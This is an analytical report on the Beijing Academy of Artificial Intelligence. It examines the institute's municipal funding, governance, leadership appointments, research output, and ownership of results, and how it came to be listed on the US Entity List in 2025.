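A more specific risk is that scientists are paid twice for the same work. A professor who holds a Zhiyuan grant also draws a university salary and may have a national grant on a closely related subject. Shared funding is normal in science and often sensible, as with Objects365, whose paper acknowledged three funders. It becomes a problem when a scientist charges the same hours or equipment to two grants, or tells each funder that its money alone produced the same result. Without budget lines, it is harder for an auditor to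 tell whether this has happened. BAAI could have limited the risk by asking scholars to declare their other grants, but none of the published accounts of the programme mentions such a rule.

BAAI's dependence on one funder may matter more in the long run. The commission supplied the only cash for which anyone gave a figure, and its official duties include setting up, managing and serving new-type institutions. A scientist with complete control over a grant still depends on the city to renew it. In the October measures, the city promised to increase steady support for basic research but committed no sum to any institute.

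The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission plans to spend 10.34 billion yuan in 2026, almost 9% more than its initial budget for 2025, partly because of increased support for new-type research institutions, according to its *北京市科学技术委员会2026年度部门预算信息公开*. The total is more than twice what it spent in 2019, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the commission has since merged its work with that of the committee that runs the Zhongguancun science park. That committee spent 1.85 billion yuan in 2025, according to the commission's *2025年度部门决算（公开）*. Neither document's explanatory text gives a sum for BAAI. The 340 million yuan of BAAI's first two years is a poor guide to its present budget, because the city has ten such institutions by 2026 and BAAI now builds large models as well as funding professors.

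## How to judge the government's influence over BAAI

BAAI's funding is only part of the evidence about government influence, because a city that pays for an institute can direct it closely or leave it largely alone. The rest comes from BAAI's legal form and supervision, how its leaders are chosen, who chooses the research, who owns the results and who could close the institute. Public information on these points is uneven, and publishing BAAI's articles of association would fill some of the gaps.

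### Legal form and supervision

BAAI is a private non-enterprise unit. 许 and colleagues put it in that legal category together with Beijing's institute for blockchain and edge computing. In March 2025 BAAI called itself a "private, non-profit research organization", according to Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* (2025). Chen, in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*, quotes the same description as "non-governmental, non-profit research institution". "Private" and "non-governmental" probably both translate 民办, the first word in the Chinese name of the legal form.

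Being "private" does not restrict who may pay for the body's work. A city can give a private unit grants, buy research from it and provide its offices, and the unit can rely largely on public money for as long as the city is willing to provide it.

Private units also have official supervisors. In November 2024 the civil affairs bureau of Changshou, a district of Chongqing, registered a small agricultural technology institute as a private unit. The district's agriculture committee, which had already approved the institute, became its supervising department. In its approval letter, *关于成立重庆市长寿区国科农业智能技术研究院的批复* (2024), the bureau told the institute to accept the committee's supervision of its ideological work, Party building, finances, staffing, seminars, foreign contacts and donations from abroad. BAAI is much larger and its terms may differ, but the case shows how broadly officials can supervise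 a "private" institute.

Every private non-enterprise unit in China must undergo a yearly inspection. *贵州省社会组织年度检查工作指南* (2026), a guide from Guizhou province's civil affairs department, sets out the national regulations. Each unit must send the office that registered it a report on its compliance with the law and state policy, its activities, its finances, and changes in its staff and organisation. If a unit refuses inspection, the office can warn it or suspend its activities, and in serious cases cancel its registration.

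The main missing fact is which department supervises BAAI. It is most likely the Beijing Science and Technology Commission. The Changshou letter gives the supervising department, legal representative and starting capital (two million yuan) of the institute it covers, so a similar letter would probably identify BAAI's supervising department.

### Who appoints the leaders

Both of BAAI's top posts have changed hands since 2018. Huang Tiejun was head of the institute in 2021. By June 2024 Wang Zhongyuan had succeeded him, and a photograph in Chen's article shows Wang speaking as head at BAAI's annual conference. By the time of his 2026 interview, Huang had become chairman, a post first held by Zhang Hongjiang. The exact dates of both changes are uncertain.

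It is also unclear who made these appointments. Under the ministry's 2019 rules, Wang's appointment should have gone through BAAI's board, while the choice of chairman depends on BAAI's articles. Huang's rise from dean to chairman suggests continuity, but he could have been chosen either by an independent board that valued his experience or by a city government that trusted him.

Neither Zhang nor Huang was a city official, but this is weak evidence of BAAI's independence because serving civil servants could not have sat on its board.

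The city may influence BAAI through its strategic guidance committee instead. 许 and colleagues propose a general model for research institutes in which the bodies responsible for strategy also appoint senior managers, judge performance and amend the institute's articles. These bodies would include representatives of the sponsoring department, alongside scientists, managers and entrepreneurs. If BAAI's committee follows this model, the city could influence appointments without a seat on the board. But 许 and colleagues do not list the committee's members, and they say only that the committees of private institutes consider major questions. A rule that the commission must approve the board's candidate would be much stronger evidence of control.

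### Money and the research agenda

Apart from the commission's 340 million yuan, little is publicly known about BAAI's income. The summary by 于 and colleagues does not separate public money from company money. BAAI must include its finances in a yearly report to its registering office, so officials should have the figures.

A funder's influence depends on how badly the institute would suffer without the money. In 2019 BAAI mainly supported professors who had university salaries, and most of them could have kept working if the grants had stopped. By 2021 it had a large full-time staff, and a cut in city funding would have threatened their jobs. The academy probably became more dependent on the city as it grew, unless its other income grew just as fast.

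The city set the general field of research, and the scholars chose their own questions within it. But building a large AI model requires somebody to commit many engineers and a great deal of computing power to one design, so we can't infer from the scholars' freedom who approved Wudao 2.0, BAAI's 2021 model.

BAAI also has an academic committee and an evaluation committee, which 许 and colleagues present as a way to give scientists power while keeping them within a system of governance. Their article includes no case in which either committee, or a city official, changed or stopped a project. Such a case would show more about the government's influence than an organisation chart does, as would the guidance committee's minutes, particularly from the months when BAAI was deciding to build large models.

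### The output after three years

Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Party committee, reported that in its first three years BAAI had helped publish more than 1,470 papers at leading conferences and in journals. According to the newspaper, the academy had also filed 78 Chinese patent applications, obtained 44 invention patents and registered 24 software copyrights.

The word "assisted" matters because most of BAAI's scholars had other employers and many probably had other funders. If the 94 part-time scholars had produced all the papers, each would have averaged about 16 in three years, or roughly five a year. The head of a large university laboratory can publish that many without BAAI's help. The full-time staff must have written some of the papers, but Beijing Daily did not count the two groups' papers separately.

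It also did not say how much the scholars had published before they joined. BAAI deliberately chose successful scientists, so a high total was likely whether or not its money made a difference. A better test would compare what the scholars published with what candidates who narrowly missed selection published over the same years. This would require BAAI to share its selection records.

Dividing the 44 patent grants by the 78 applications does not give a success rate, because a patent office may take years to decide on an application and some of the grants may not come from those 78. A grant shows that an invention met the legal tests for a patent, not that anyone finds it useful. Beijing Daily also credited BAAI with several firsts, including Wudao, as China's first home-grown model with more than a trillion parameters, and the world's first AI security platform for reliable algorithms. The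 claim about Wudao is specific enough to check, but the claim about the platform depends on what counts as one.

These figures matter for judging official influence because local governments can tie an institution's support to its results. If the commission rewarded large numbers of papers and patents, scientists would have a reason to prefer safe topics that produced them quickly, even if they could spend their grants freely. The measures the commission used for BAAI are not known. 许 and colleagues recommend judging institutes over cycles of about five years, which would reduce this pressure.

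### Ownership and closure

Results from BAAI's joint laboratories belonged to the institution that did the work, so the city did not acquire Megvii's data or software by paying for the research. 于 and colleagues thought new intellectual property arrangements at BAAI and two other Beijing institutes helped scientists and businesses work together. BAAI gives away much of what it makes itself. By March 2025 it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 data sets, and the models had been downloaded more than 600 million times, according to Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

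BAAI releases those models openly, so the city has no exclusive access to them, although government bodies can use them like everyone else. The grant agreements would show whether officials also have rights to work that BAAI keeps private, or can ask it to delay a release.

The ministry's 2019 rules let whoever establishes a new-type institution dissolve it. For BAAI, this most probably means the commission and Haidian District, perhaps acting for the city government. The registering office can separately cancel the registration after a serious breach of the inspection rules. If BAAI had no other large source of money, the city could also effectively close it by not renewing its funding.

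### Weak boards

Too little oversight may also harm an institute. The ministry's evaluation centre found weaknesses at eight Beijing institutions in 2022, but the summary by 孙 and colleagues names only one of them, the National Institute of Biological Sciences, so the findings cannot be treated as a verdict on BAAI. The reported problem with long-term sustainability can include money but is not limited to it.

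许 and colleagues describe the problems more directly. Besides boards too busy or too detached to govern, they describe institutes with plenty of money, staff and equipment but an incomplete management team. They say some chairmen hold such high rank that they can hardly do the job, and nobody can enforce their terms of office or assess their work. They recommend giving these chairmen a deputy or an executive board member to do the work. They mention BAAI only as an example of sound structure and do not say that it has any of these faults.

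This praise calls for some caution because the article's lead author is very probably the Xu Qiang who headed the Beijing Science and Technology Commission when BAAI opened. The article gives his affiliation as a science and education committee of Beijing's political advisory body and does not list his earlier posts. If he is the same man, he knows BAAI's structure well, but he is also describing something his own department helped build.

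### The US Entity List decision

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to the Entity List, its list of foreign bodies to which exports of controlled goods need a licence. In its rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the bureau accused BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. It also said the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes", but did not specify what each had done.

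BAAI's suppliers now need a licence for anything that falls under US export rules, including some goods made outside the United States, and officials refuse applications by default. The bureau used slightly harsher wording, a "policy of denial", for the ten other bodies it listed in the same rule.

In its short published explanation for listing BAAI, the bureau named no purchase, model, chip or military customer. It gave more detail about the other ten entities. Six were subsidiaries of Inspur, a cloud computing company already on the list, and the bureau linked them to supercomputer projects for the Chinese government or military. The remaining four had worked on China's fastest supercomputers and supplied manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a server maker that the bureau had listed in 2019. Outsiders can check parts of those accounts, but the bureau gave them almost nothing to check about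 BAAI.

The bureau's press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), says the twelve bodies developed advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". This is a looser charge than work for defence purposes, because a user with such ties may also do civilian work. The press release does not name BAAI.

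To list a body, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They do not have to publish those facts or invite comment first. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, can add a body by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so any one department can keep BAAI on the list.

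BAAI called the decision groundless and a mistake, and asked the US government to withdraw it. In the statement quoted by Global Times, Chen and Cheng, the academy stressed that it was private and non-profit, shared its results openly and took part in international talks on AI safety. It compared AI to electricity, saying that it belongs to everyone. These are reasons to value BAAI's work, but they do not answer the charge, because a non-profit institute can take a defence contract and an army can use an open model. In the quoted passages, BAAI does not discuss chips or purchases of American goods.

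China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the listings the next day. They were defending all the Chinese organizations affected, including ordinary companies, so their protest has little bearing on how close BAAI is to the central government.

BAAI was probably still on the Entity List in 2026, given how hard removal is, but only the bureau's current list can confirm this. Liang and Hu (2026) reported in *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* that the US National Science Foundation planned to bar the projects it funds from working with organizations on the Entity List and other restricted lists, starting in fiscal year 2027. If BAAI is still listed and the plan goes ahead, American scientists could not use the foundation's grants to work with it, even on AI safety.

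### Common errors

"Non-profit" describes what an institute does with a surplus. It does not mean the institute is independent, though BAAI's reply to the listing implies that it does. The Changshou institute is also non-profit, and a government department supervises its staffing and ideological work.

Public funding is poor evidence that the government controlled BAAI day to day. The city probably had the most influence when it decided whether to renew the academy's funding and on what terms. The minister's presence at the launch does not show that the Ministry of Science and Technology paid for BAAI.

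The Entity List decision is an official finding of reasonable cause, not proof that BAAI did military work. The departments that made it may have secret intelligence, so the lack of published evidence does not clear the academy. Even proof of a defence project would not show whether the city, the army, a company or BAAI's own scientists had chosen it.
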